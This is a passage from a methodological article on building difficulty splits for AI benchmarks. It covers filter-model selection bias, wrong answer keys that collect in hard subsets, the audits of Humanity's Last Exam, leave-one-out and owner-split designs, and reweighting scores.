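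The published scores come from longer conversations built from the requests, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Two language models rated each reply for safety from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filtering families with three from other families: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2.

| Family | Models | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
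| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outside models | 3 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

The 15 models average about 7.3, roughly 1.1 points above the outside models. The difference is not significant in a test that treats each model as one observation (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that the Claude and GPT models are simply safer, since a general advantage from filtering should have raised the scores of all five families.

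That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. With only three outside models, a p-value of 0.30 is weak evidence, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points. The families also differ in safety, so the Gemini models could have gained half a point from the filter and still scored below the outside models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and say they can't fully rule out an effect of filtering.

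They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only tested model that had been used as a filter, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. But the family average implies a score of about 8.0 for the third Claude model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sonnet 4 therefore scored between its two relatives, as their general abilities would suggest with or without a small advantage.

A model can also shape a benchmark by writing its questions. Liu and colleagues tested this using a stronger design that adjusted for each model's average score and each question's difficulty. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on others, while Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. Dekoninck and colleagues had three models each write 65 research-level mathematics questions. Gemini 4 Argon solved 51.5% of its own questions and 76.2% and 72.3% of those written by the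 other two. Its questions were also the hardest for the other models, and the models ranked in the same order on all three sets. Neither study found that models generally did better on their own questions, but writing a question is a different kind of influence from voting on it.

### Later models on MathArena Apex

MathArena Apex shows how a strict selection rule affects comparisons over time. Its twelve problems are those that Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 each failed four times in August 2025. The best score on them has since reached 80%. Dekoninck and colleagues name the four filter models but give no guidance on comparing them with later models.

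Comparing the four models with others needs care because the split includes only problems that all four failed, and no other model's results affected the selection. If a chart showed GPT-5 at 0% and a later model at 80%, the gap would reflect both real progress and this selection effect. The shared score of 0% also hides any differences among the four. New runs would give each of them 48 new attempts, with each success adding about 2 points to its score.

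Adding the companion shortlist also helps. It contains the 48 candidates on which some but not all of the 16 filtering attempts failed. The combined set of 60 problems leaves out only those that the four models solved on every attempt, so a score on it depends much less on their failures. However, the best score on the shortlist is 94%, which leaves little room to separate the strongest models.

### Marking the filter models in a results table

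A results table should mark every filter model and any others from the same model line. Li recommends reporting these models separately and stating whether the scored answers are the same ones used to select the hard questions. If they are, readers know the direction of the bias. Builders should also publish the names of the panel members, the threshold, the treatment of ties and each member's result on every question. Readers can then remove a model's vote, rebuild the hard subset and see how much its score changes.

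Evaluators should also rerun the filter models before scoring them, giving them as many attempts as every other model. A new run removes the guaranteed disadvantage but not the whole penalty, so the marks should stay in the table. If evaluators choose the questions with one group of models and score another, as Zheng and Yang did by dividing the models' owners between the groups, no model helps select the questions it is scored on, though related models may still be in both groups.

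DeonticBench would be a good place to apply these rules because GPT-5.2 helped select its hard tasks and GPT-5.1 did not. If rerunning GPT-5.2 on the same tasks closed most of the gap between the two models, selection would probably explain the gap. Otherwise, the models would still need to be compared on tasks that neither helped select.

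## Are the failed questions hard, or mislabelled or unlucky?

A question is labelled hard just because the filter model's answer did not match the answer key. The question may be too difficult for the model, but there are at least three other possible explanations. The key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous and the model's answer defensible, or the model may have been unlucky on a question it usually gets right. A split based on failures groups all four kinds of question together, though models' results on them differ when they try again.

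| Cause of the failure | Same model, second run | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Real difficulty | Usually fails again | More likely to succeed |
| Wrong key | Fails again, unless it repeats the key's mistake | Fails, often more reliably |
| Ambiguous question | Depends on the reading it chooses | Depends on the reading it chooses |
| Bad luck | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds |

### How wrong keys collect in the hard subset

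Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong keys, and the filter model never happens to give the wrong answer in the key. All 30 questions then count as failures. A filter model that scores 80% fails 200 questions, so 15% of its hard subset is faulty. A filter model that scores 95% fails only 50, so 60% of its hard subset is faulty. If w is the share of wrong keys in the pool and p is the filter model's score,

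faulty share of the hard subset = w / (1 − p).

| Filter model's score | Hard questions | Faulty share | Hard-subset score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 200 | 15% | 85% |
| 90% | 100 | 30% | 70% |
| 95% | 50 | 60% | 40% |
| 97% | 30 | 100% | 0% |

If 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, the effect on a pooled score is small, but those questions can make up most of a hard subset made by a strong model. The formula overstates the share of faulty questions if the filter model gives some of the same wrong answers as the key, for example because the keyed answer is a common misconception. If the 95% model matched 10 of the 30 wrong keys, those questions would move to the easy subset, and 40% of the hard subset would be faulty.

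Wrong answer keys can also make outside models appear to confirm a split. Suppose the 95% filter model's other 20 failures are random, and an outside model has the same score and also fails sound questions at random. The outside model gets 98% of the easy subset and 39% of the hard subset, a gap of 59 points, even though no sound question is harder than any other. A gap in outside models' scores therefore shows that the filter model's failures were not just bad luck, but it doesn't show that the questions are difficult.

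Adding filter models doesn't solve this problem. Suppose four models each score 80%, and an evaluator keeps only the questions that all four fail. This removes every sound question that at least one model solves but keeps all 30 questions with wrong keys. If 60 sound questions remain, a third of the hard subset is faulty, compared with 15% when a single model is the filter.

### Bad luck and second runs

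When a filter model is retested on its own hard subset, it usually gets some of the questions right. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because luck contributed to the first.

Suppose a model always solves 500 of 1,000 questions, never solves 200, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 300. On average, it gets 650 right in its first run. The 350 it fails become the hard subset, which contains the 200 it never solves and 150 on which it was unlucky. In a second run, the unchanged model solves about 75 of those 150, so it scores 21% on questions it had just failed. It also fails about 75 questions in the easy subset, so its overall score stays at 65%.

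The evaluator can reduce this effect by running the filter model several times and keeping only the questions it fails every time.

| Filtering runs | Hard questions | Of these, solvable half the time | Score on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 150 | 21% |
| 2 | 275 | 75 | 14% |
| 4 | 219 | 19 | 4% |
| 8 | 201 | 1 | 0.3% |

This rule also changes the meaning of "hard", because after eight runs it excludes nearly every question the model can sometimes solve. A majority rule is less strict. A question that the model solves 80% of the time has a 20% chance of entering the hard subset after one run, but only a 6% chance if the model must fail at least three of five runs.

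Running the filter model more times removes questions it failed through bad luck from the hard subset, but not questions with wrong answer keys. If 30 of the 200 questions that the model never solves have wrong keys, their share of the hard subset rises from 9% after one run to 15% after eight. Rerunning the model without checking the keys therefore makes the hard subset more stable but increases its proportion of faulty questions.

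Strong models sometimes fail simple tasks by chance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four similar ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, and each succeeded at least once on every family. But they averaged only 85.8% of families when a family counted only if the model made no mistakes across repeats and variants. A split based on a single run of one of these models would label 2% to 4% of the prompts hard, even though the model can sometimes solve each of those prompts or a close variant.

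### When people disagree about the answer

Some failures occur on questions that people also disagree about. Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with 18 filter models and looked at how much human annotators had agreed on the examples each filter kept. Five crowdworkers had labelled each evaluation example in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets' builders accepted an example only if at least three chose the same label.

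The stronger the filter model, the less the annotators agreed on the examples that survived. Agreement was high on the examples that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. The surviving sets did not shrink steadily as the filters became stronger, so their size can't explain the pattern.

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the low-agreement examples were ambiguous, mislabelled, or difficult enough for careless people to get wrong. They also expect that combining several filter models would not solve the problem, because all their filters selected such examples too often.

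Low agreement among annotators can reflect genuine disagreement rather than faulty data. Phang and colleagues cite earlier research that found such disagreement on examples of this kind. They argue that accuracy is then the wrong measure, because it reduces the annotators' answers to a majority vote. A better test would measure how well models predict the distribution of people's answers.

The choice of scoring method can reverse the result. Suppose three of five annotators say that one sentence implies another, and the other two say that the first neither implies nor contradicts the second. Three models assign the following probabilities. The distance in the last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the annotators' 60% and 40%.

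| Model | Implies | Neither | Scored by majority label | Distance in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | Right | 35 |
| B | 55% | 45% | Right | 5 |
| C | 45% | 55% | Wrong | 15 |

A scores higher than C on accuracy, although C is closer to what people answered. Five labels give only a rough estimate of how people's answers are split, so Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more annotations for such examples before scoring models against that split.

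### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

All four causes of failure appear in Humanity's Last Exam, whose 2,500 questions are mostly in mathematics and science. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how six models were used to filter the questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, while o1-mini and o1-preview tried only those without images.

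A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, about 24% of the exam, the paper's appendix says one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. The main text instead requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two rules conflict if, for example, one of six models solves a question with ten options. The question passes under the appendix rule but fails under the main text's rule, because the models' average of 17% is above the 10% expected from guessing.

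The question writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions (19% of the attempts) went on to human reviewers. A filter like this is much more likely to pass a question with a wrong answer key than a sound question, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and no model gave the keyed answer, all 2,100 would have passed, and 16% of the questions sent to reviewers would have been faulty.

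When Phan and colleagues retested the filter models on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions that models solved on the second try, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

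That warning holds even with 2,500 questions, where the standard error of a 3% score is only about a third of a point and a rise to 5% would be statistically clear. The higher score could belong to a model that is no more capable than the filter models, but whose own failures weren't used to select the questions.

### Faulty questions in the exam

The human review could not catch every wrong reference answer. Reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. After publishing the exam, the organisers offered rewards for reported errors and commissioned audits. Experts disagreed with the reference answer on 15.4% of questions overall, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

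Critics had estimated that closer to 30% of the answers in biology and chemistry were wrong. Phan and colleagues reply that one reviewer is not enough to judge an answer, because another may know an old paper or a basic concept that supports it. In their own audit of biology, chemistry and health, the disagreement rate was 18%, but it would have been 25% if they had counted every question that any reviewer objected to. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they can keep updating.

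In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer. They found a similar error rate, with 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The 95% interval, about 10% to 25%, includes both of the organisers' estimates.

Other physics questions had more than one defensible answer. One asked for a calculation with Basquin's law, which relates repeated stress to a material's life, and required the maximum number of stress cycles. The reference answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that chose 1 million would fail even if its reasoning was correct.

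In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions as written, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written solution, which does not affect a model's score, and the uncertain questions may be sound, so these counts don't mean that nearly three quarters of the exam had wrong answer keys.

One of their corrections shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong answer key from an ambiguous question. The question concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it, and asked how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because small numerical differences arise in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate, but an engineer could still defend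 the original answer as a description of real systems.

To see how much the faults mattered, Zhai and colleagues ran seven models five times on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections. Scores rose by 8 to 12 points overall. On the questions where they had changed the question or the answer, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%.

For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so those questions must make up roughly a quarter of the text-only exam. GPT-5.2 originally scored 33% on all the text-only questions but only 14% on the changed ones. If the exam had been split by whether GPT-5.2 failed each question, these faulty questions would therefore have made up about 34% of the failures but only 11% of the successes.

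The gain may overstate how much the answer keys improved. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence when they revised questions, although human experts made the final decisions. A mistake shared by several models could have influenced a correction and raised scores without making the key more accurate.

A question that every model fails is not necessarily hard either. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson) tested 29 models on 513 text-only questions. All 29 failed 85 of them (17%), which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign of extreme difficulty. But if 29 models guessed independently among five options, they would all be wrong on only about 0.15% of questions. Models' guesses are not independent, but so many shared failures suggest a common cause, which could be a wrong answer key.

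### What later models have solved

Later models have solved a large part of the exam.

| When | Questions | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Full exam | o1 | 8.0% |
| Early 2026 | Text-only questions, original keys | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% |
| Early 2026 | Text-only questions, with corrections | Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% |
| October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |
| November 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% |

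The last result comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of the exam with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index in October. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model gets one attempt per question and no tools. The rows use different questions and conditions, so the differences between them don't measure progress exactly.

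The physics questions show the same trend. On the 79 that Yeadon and colleagues kept for their main experiment, three models released in 2026 reached the right answer in 65% of attempts. The researchers had first corrected the reference answers to 14 of these questions. With the original answers, a model that was always right would have scored only about 82%.

The higher scores suggest that most of the original failures reflected real difficulty, since models could not match 74% of the answer keys if most were wrong. However, the questions have been public since 2025, so some answers may have entered models' training data, and a model with web access might look others up. A model could match even a wrong key in these ways.

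Suppose the 15.4% of questions on which experts disagreed all had wrong answer keys, and Claude Fable 5.2 matched none of them. Those questions would make up about 60% of the 25.8% that it failed. An evaluator who built a new hard subset from its failures would then collect more questions with wrong keys than difficult questions.

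## How can a split be built to hold across models?

A split holds across models if the questions labelled hard are also harder for models that weren't used to label them. Evaluators can make this more likely by using more filter models, by separating the models that choose the questions from the models they score, or by taking the labels from people. They can also keep questions of every difficulty and adjust the scores. All of these methods need a pool with few faulty questions, because a wrong answer key or a missing table makes a question hard for nearly every model.

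### A large, fixed panel

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FINEXAM-10K*, used 17 models to grade the difficulty of 10,198 multiple-choice questions. The questions come from preparation material for two finance qualifications, the CFA and the FRM. Ten of the models ran on their providers' servers and seven on the researchers' own machines. Each model answered every question once, and a question's score is the average of the two groups' success rates:

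s = ½ × (share of the 10 hosted models that were right + share of the 7 local models that were right).

A question is easy if s is at least two thirds, hard if s is at most one third, and medium otherwise. This gave 6,578 easy, 2,183 medium and 1,437 hard questions.

A panel this large makes the labels fairly stable. When Lin and colleagues weighted all 17 models equally, 95.8% of the labels stayed the same. They also randomly divided the panel into groups of eight and nine models 200 times and compared how the two groups ranked the questions. The average rank correlation was 0.82, which implies a correlation of about 0.90 between two full panels of this kind.

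That estimate applies only to panels with a similar mix of models. Seven of the 17 models come from OpenAI, and they carry 39% of the weight. A random division usually puts some of them in each group, so the two groups resemble each other more than panels from different developers would. Lin and colleagues therefore describe the labels as difficulty for this panel and do not extend their results to arbitrary future models.

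Guessing also affects how the cut-offs sort questions. CFA questions have three options, so a model that guesses is right a third of the time, which is also the cut-off for hard. If all 17 models guessed independently on every CFA question, about half of the questions would count as hard and nearly all the rest as medium. A higher cut-off for hard would put more of these questions in the hard group.

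A larger panel does not fix questions that are missing information. In the original material, several questions often share a case description or a table, and some lost it when the material was split into separate questions. Lin and colleagues checked for this after fixing the labels.

| Label | Questions | Missing necessary material |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,578 | 649 (10%) |
| Medium | 2,183 | 859 (39%) |
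| Hard | 1,437 | 1,065 (74%) |

These questions were hard across the 17 models, but much of the difficulty was unrelated to finance. Lin and colleagues therefore base their conclusions about reasoning on the 7,625 complete questions, of which only 372 are hard.

### Leaving the scored model out

An evaluator can remove a model's influence on its own hard subset by calculating difficulty from the other models' answers. Ravikiran and Vohra did this in their study of misleading hints. For model m and question i, their difficulty score is

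d(m, i) = (number of other models that answered i correctly) / (M − 1),

where M is the number of models. They had four, so the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With their cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75, a question is hard for a model if the other three all failed it and easy if all three answered it correctly.

Their experiment only worked because the difficulty score left out the tested model's own answer. They measured how often a model gave up a right answer after a misleading hint, so they counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly. If that answer had been part of the score, every such question would have scored at least 0.25, and none could have counted as hard. With the model left out, the switching rate was 6.6% on easy English questions and 27.8% on hard ones, though the second figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 13.9% to 41.7%.

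Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to their panel and recalculated each model's difficulty labels using only the other 16 models. Each model is then scored on a split it did not help make, which removes the own-vote penalty. All 17 models had large gaps between easy and hard questions, from 46 points for Hawkish-8B to 79 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The missing tables and case descriptions probably account for part of these gaps.

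The labels for the 372 complete hard questions were not recalculated. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on this subset, at 54.6%, but its own failures helped select the questions, so a new model with the same ability would probably score slightly higher.

The main drawback of leaving out the model being scored is that each model gets a different hard subset. In the ten-question example at the start, suppose a question is hard for a model if both other models failed it. A is scored on questions 6 and 10, B on 7 and 10, and C on 8, 9 and 10. Their scores are 50%, 50% and 67%, but only question 10 is in all three subsets.

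With 17 models, the subsets differ much less. Removing any one model left the order of the questions almost unchanged (correlation of at least 0.98). Strong models still have a small advantage, because removing one lowers the panel's average success rate and brings more questions under the cut-off for hard.

The method also keeps related models on the panel when it removes a model. Removing GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, leaves six other OpenAI models with 37% of the remaining weight. Removing every model from the same line or developer would be safer, if enough others remain.

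### Choosing questions with one group and scoring another

If there are many models, evaluators can choose the questions with half of them and score the other half. Zheng and Yang divided models by owner, meaning the account that published them, because one account often publishes several versions of the same model. Their aim was to find questions that treat model lines alike, but the design also suits a difficulty split:

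1. Assign every owner, with all of its models, to one of two groups.
2. Calculate each question's success rate in the first group and label the hard questions.
3. Fix the labels, then score only the models in the second group.
4. Swap the groups and repeat.

Each model is then scored on questions selected without using its own answers or those of other models by the same owner. Unlike the leave-one-out method, this one gives all the models in a group the same hard subset, so an evaluator can rank them against each other. Models from different groups are still scored on different questions, so Zheng and Yang compared pairs of models within each group and then combined the counts.

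They also kept the mix of questions constant. They sorted each benchmark into cells by subject and difficulty, kept half of the questions in each cell, and weighted them so that the cell counted as much as before. If a cell had 40 questions and they kept 20, each one counted twice. An evaluator making a hard subset can't hold difficulty constant but can keep the same mix of subjects. Otherwise the subset might be mostly mathematics, for example, and a model's gap would partly reflect weakness in mathematics.

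Two owners can publish closely related models, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, and these may fall into opposite groups. Li notes that the influence of related models from other owners is still an open question. Dividing the models by line, as Li did to estimate difficulty on MMLU, solves most of this problem, but each set of labels then depends on fewer lines.

The design also needs far more models than most evaluators have. Zheng and Yang ranked between 204 and 673 models per benchmark, after keeping only one for each combination of owner and line. Even with that many models, nearly tied models from the same line swapped places about 10 percentage points more often on the chosen questions than on comparable random subsets in four of the five benchmarks.

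### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Public leaderboards hold answers from thousands of models, and item response theory can use these answers to estimate each question's difficulty. Kordi and colleagues did this with the Rasch model and divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty. Unlike a two-way split, ten groups can show whether accuracy falls steadily as difficulty rises.

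When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions by difficulty exactly as their success rates would. It adds information when different models answered different questions. Suppose 60% of a group of strong models solve question X and 60% of a group of weaker models solve question Y. If the strong models have an ability of 2 and the weaker ones 0, the estimated difficulties are about 1.6 for X and −0.4 for Y. A model with an ability of 1 then has a 36% chance of solving X and an 80% chance of solving Y, although the two questions have the same success rate.

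The labels still depend on which models are on the leaderboard. Kordi and colleagues checked their labels on Qwen3 models, but many models on that leaderboard are derived from earlier Qwen models. A test on an unrelated model family would be stronger evidence that the labels hold across models.

Easy2Hard-Bench, which Ding and colleagues published in 2024, estimates difficulty from the results of both people and models. The estimates for about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) come from secondary school students' results, while those for three datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard come from language models' results. According to Kordi and colleagues, the models were chosen by searching for the group whose difficulty ranking best matched human judgments. This makes the labels easier for people to interpret, but it may make them less accurate for models in general,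 because the search favours models that happen to fail on the questions people find hard.

### Labels from people

Difficulty labels from people don't depend on any model's failures, so they put no filter model at a disadvantage and don't change when a new model appears. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels for 150 questions on Arabic grammar, spelling and reading. Three annotators rated each question easy, medium or hard, and the majority rating became the label, which gave 50 easy, 74 medium and 26 hard questions.

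With only 26 hard questions, a model that gets half of them right has a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 69% for its accuracy. Human labels are expensive, so sets like this tend to be small, which makes it difficult to tell whether models do worse on the hard questions.

People and models may find different questions hard, which is the larger problem. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) tested six models on 360 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Experts had rated the problems 7, 8 or 9 on a difficulty scale. The ratings correlated strongly (0.80) with human competitors' scores, but the models' accuracy was about the same at all three levels. A split between levels 7 and 9 would therefore have produced almost no gap in accuracy for these models.

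The six models included several small, older ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and stronger models might show a gap. The Putnam problems cover only the top of the difficulty scale. On two benchmarks with a wider range of problems, Helzerman and colleagues found moderate correlations between human ratings and measures taken from the models' solutions. Human labels may separate school exercises from olympiad problems for most models, but not two kinds of olympiad problem from each other.

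*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) makes a case for using human difficulty labels. The study used probes, which are simple statistical predictors trained on a language model's internal activations. Across 60 models, probes recovered human-labelled difficulty well, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 on AMC problems, but recovered difficulty derived from language models' results much less well. While one small model was trained to solve mathematics problems, the signal for human-labelled difficulty grew stronger and the signal for model-derived difficulty weakened. The study concludes that model-derived labels become misaligned as models improve.

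However, the two kinds of label came from different sets of questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the result. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. Human difficulty was again easier to recover, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

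But a label can be easy to recover from a model's activations without predicting what the model gets wrong. When Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures, probes trained on the model's own results did better than human difficulty at every reasoning setting. As the model reasoned longer, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. Part of this fall may be a ceiling effect, because the model fails fewer problems when it reasons longer.

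These findings support using human labels to describe how models do on questions that people find hard, but not as a substitute for measuring the gap.

### Labels from the task itself

Some labels come from the questions themselves, such as the number of steps in a solution or the school grade of an exam. They are easy to obtain and don't depend on any model, but their correlation with difficulty for models varies across benchmarks. In the datasets that Kordi and colleagues studied, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and −0.08 on MATH, which contains competition problems. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 with estimated difficulty on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

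The CFA questions show how damaged questions can make a sound label look wrong. The exam has three levels, and all 17 models on the panel scored lower on Level II than on Level III. Lin and colleagues conclude from this that exam level alone does not determine difficulty, but the results on complete questions are different.

| Model | Questions | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
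| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All | 91.0% | 71.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Complete only | 98.1% | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | All | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | Complete only | 82.7% | 73.7% | 71.6% |

On the complete questions, scores fall from each level to the next for 14 of the 17 models, as the order of the exams would suggest. Level II had seemed hardest mainly because more of its questions were missing their tables or case descriptions. When human or curriculum labels don't match models' results, evaluators should therefore check the questions before rejecting the labels.

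### Correcting scores for difficulty

An evaluator can also keep questions of every difficulty and correct for having too many hard ones. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, start from the fact that a model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy at each level of difficulty:

overall accuracy = Σ p(h) × R(h),

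where p(h) is the share of questions at difficulty h and R(h) is the model's accuracy on them. Making a benchmark harder changes the shares. If R(h) stays the same, the evaluator can put the original shares back into the formula and recover the score on the original pool.

Suppose a harder version of a benchmark has the following make-up.

| Difficulty | Share of the pool | Share of the harder version | Model's accuracy |
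|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 20% | 95% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 30% |

The model scores 55% on the harder version. Weighting the same three accuracies by the original shares gives 81%, the model's expected score on the pool.

The correction depends on three conditions. The evaluator must know what share of the original pool was at each difficulty level. Every level must still be present, because accuracy at a missing level cannot be calculated. The questions kept at each level must be a random sample of the pool's questions at that level.

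Many hard-only benchmarks fail the second condition. MMLU-Pro removed every question that most of its filter models could answer, so it can't be used to estimate accuracy on those questions. SMART filtering kept a random tenth of its easy questions. Counting each of those ten times would correct for that step, but not for the method's other deletions.

Keeping very few easy questions makes the corrected score less precise. If the harder version in the example has 1,000 questions, the standard error of the corrected score is about 1.2 points with 200 easy questions kept and about 3 points with only 20.

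Selection by one model's failures breaks the third condition for some models. The evaluator keeps only questions that the filter model got wrong, so that model scores 0% at every difficulty level on the answers used for selection, and reweighting cannot recover its score on the original pool. Reweighted scores for related models would also be too low. Reweighting could still work for an unrelated model if its success depended only on a question's difficulty and not on whether the filter model had failed it. Questions written to defeat a particular model also break the condition, because they were never drawn from the original pool.

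Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images with two kinds of neural network. They made harder versions of the sets, for example by combining a random sample of images with the most difficult of the remaining ones. They report that the correction recovers performance on the original images when the added images come from the same source.

Training on the harder images could improve a network's accuracy on difficult images but reduce it on easy ones, especially when few easy images remained. An average would hide this change, so Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each level of difficulty. They also recommend measuring difficulty with models that predate the harder version of the benchmark, so that its influence on later models doesn't affect the measurement.

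### Testing a finished split

Evaluators have to measure a split's effect on other models, however they make the split. The following procedure needs only a few models and can reveal most of the problems described so far.

1. Check samples of easy and hard questions by hand for wrong keys, missing material and more than one defensible answer.
2. Fix the filter models, prompts and cut-offs before scoring any outside model.
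3. Score outside models from at least three model lines, none of them related to a filter model. Choose models whose pooled scores are well above the guessing floor and well below 100%.
4. Report each model's accuracy on the easy and hard subsets, its gap, and a 95% interval for the gap. If the pool mixes question formats, do this for each format.
5. Repeat the split with a filter model from a different line and similar accuracy, and calculate the gaps again for models unrelated to either filter.

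The first step can be quick. Lin and colleagues read 30 questions from each difficulty group and found missing material in 1 easy question, 5 medium questions and 17 hard questions. Those 90 questions were enough to show a serious problem in the hard group.

Suppose the filter model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an outside model scores 76% on those and 36% on the other 400. The gap is 40 points. Its standard error, using the formula given earlier for the time-series test, is 3.0 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 34 to 46 points. With a tenth as many questions in each subset, the interval would run from about 21 to 59 points. It would still exclude zero, but it would be too wide to compare one model's gap with another's.

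Even if the split is sound, the second filter model will not select the same questions as the first. If both filter models score 60% and their answers have a correlation of 0.40, the second fails 64% of the questions that the first failed, compared with 40% if their failures were unrelated. More than a third of the hard questions change even with this fairly strong agreement, so it is better to test whether outside models have similar gaps under both filters. If a model has a gap of 40 points under the first filter and 5 under the second, the first filter model's failures probably reflect something it shares with that model rather than general difficulty.

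The two gaps come from the same questions and answers, so their errors are related and the evaluator can't treat them as separate experiments. The evaluator can account for this with a bootstrap, which means drawing questions at random from the pool with replacement, keeping every model's answer to each question together, and calculating both gaps and their difference. Repeating this a few thousand times gives an interval for the difference.

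These intervals cover uncertainty about the questions but not about untested models. If three model lines have gaps of 38, 41 and 12 points, reporting only the average of 30 would hide the most useful result, that the split barely works for one of them. The evaluator should publish all three gaps and name the models, so users can look for the line closest to the model they want to test.

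## When is a single pooled score the safer choice?

A pooled score is safer than a hard-subset score when the comparison includes the filter model or related models, when models score near chance on the hard questions, or when the hard subset is small or unchecked. It also better supports claims about typical performance, if the pool resembles typical use. It is weakest on benchmarks that models have nearly solved, where most of the remaining differences between models are on the hard questions.

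### Why the choice of filter doesn't matter

A model's pooled score is the weighted sum pE + (1 − p)H, where p is the easy subset's share of the pool, and E and H are the model's accuracies on the easy and hard subsets. Changing the filter model moves questions between the subsets but doesn't change any model's answers. In the ten-question example at the start, B scored 83% on the easy questions and 25% on the hard ones when A was the filter, and 67% and 50% when C was. The weighted sum is 60% both times, because B answered six of the ten questions correctly.

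This holds only if every question stays in the pool or keeps its original weight. Suppose a filter model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. To save money, an evaluator builds a smaller set from all 200 hard questions and a random 200 of the easy ones. The table shows what three models would score if the sample of easy questions is typical.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Full pool | Smaller set, plain average | Smaller set, reweighted |
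|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| M | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| N | 84% | 58% | 78.8% | 71% | 78.8% |

The plain average understates the filter model's score by 30 points and wrongly ranks N above M. Reweighting corrects both errors by counting each easy question four times, because the 200 easy questions represent 800. M, for example, gets 180 easy and 80 hard questions right, so its reweighted score is (4 × 180 + 80) / 1,000, or 80%.

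Reweighting works here even for the filter model, because the smaller set includes a random sample of the questions that model solved. The smaller set has 60% fewer questions, which raises the standard error of M's score from about 1.3 points to 1.9.

### How small a difference each score can detect

Suppose a pool has 400 easy and 100 hard questions, and two models each score about 90% on the easy ones and 40% on the hard ones, or 80% overall. The standard errors for one model are:

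- pooled score: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 1.8 points
- hard score: √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 4.9 points
- gap: √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 5.1 points

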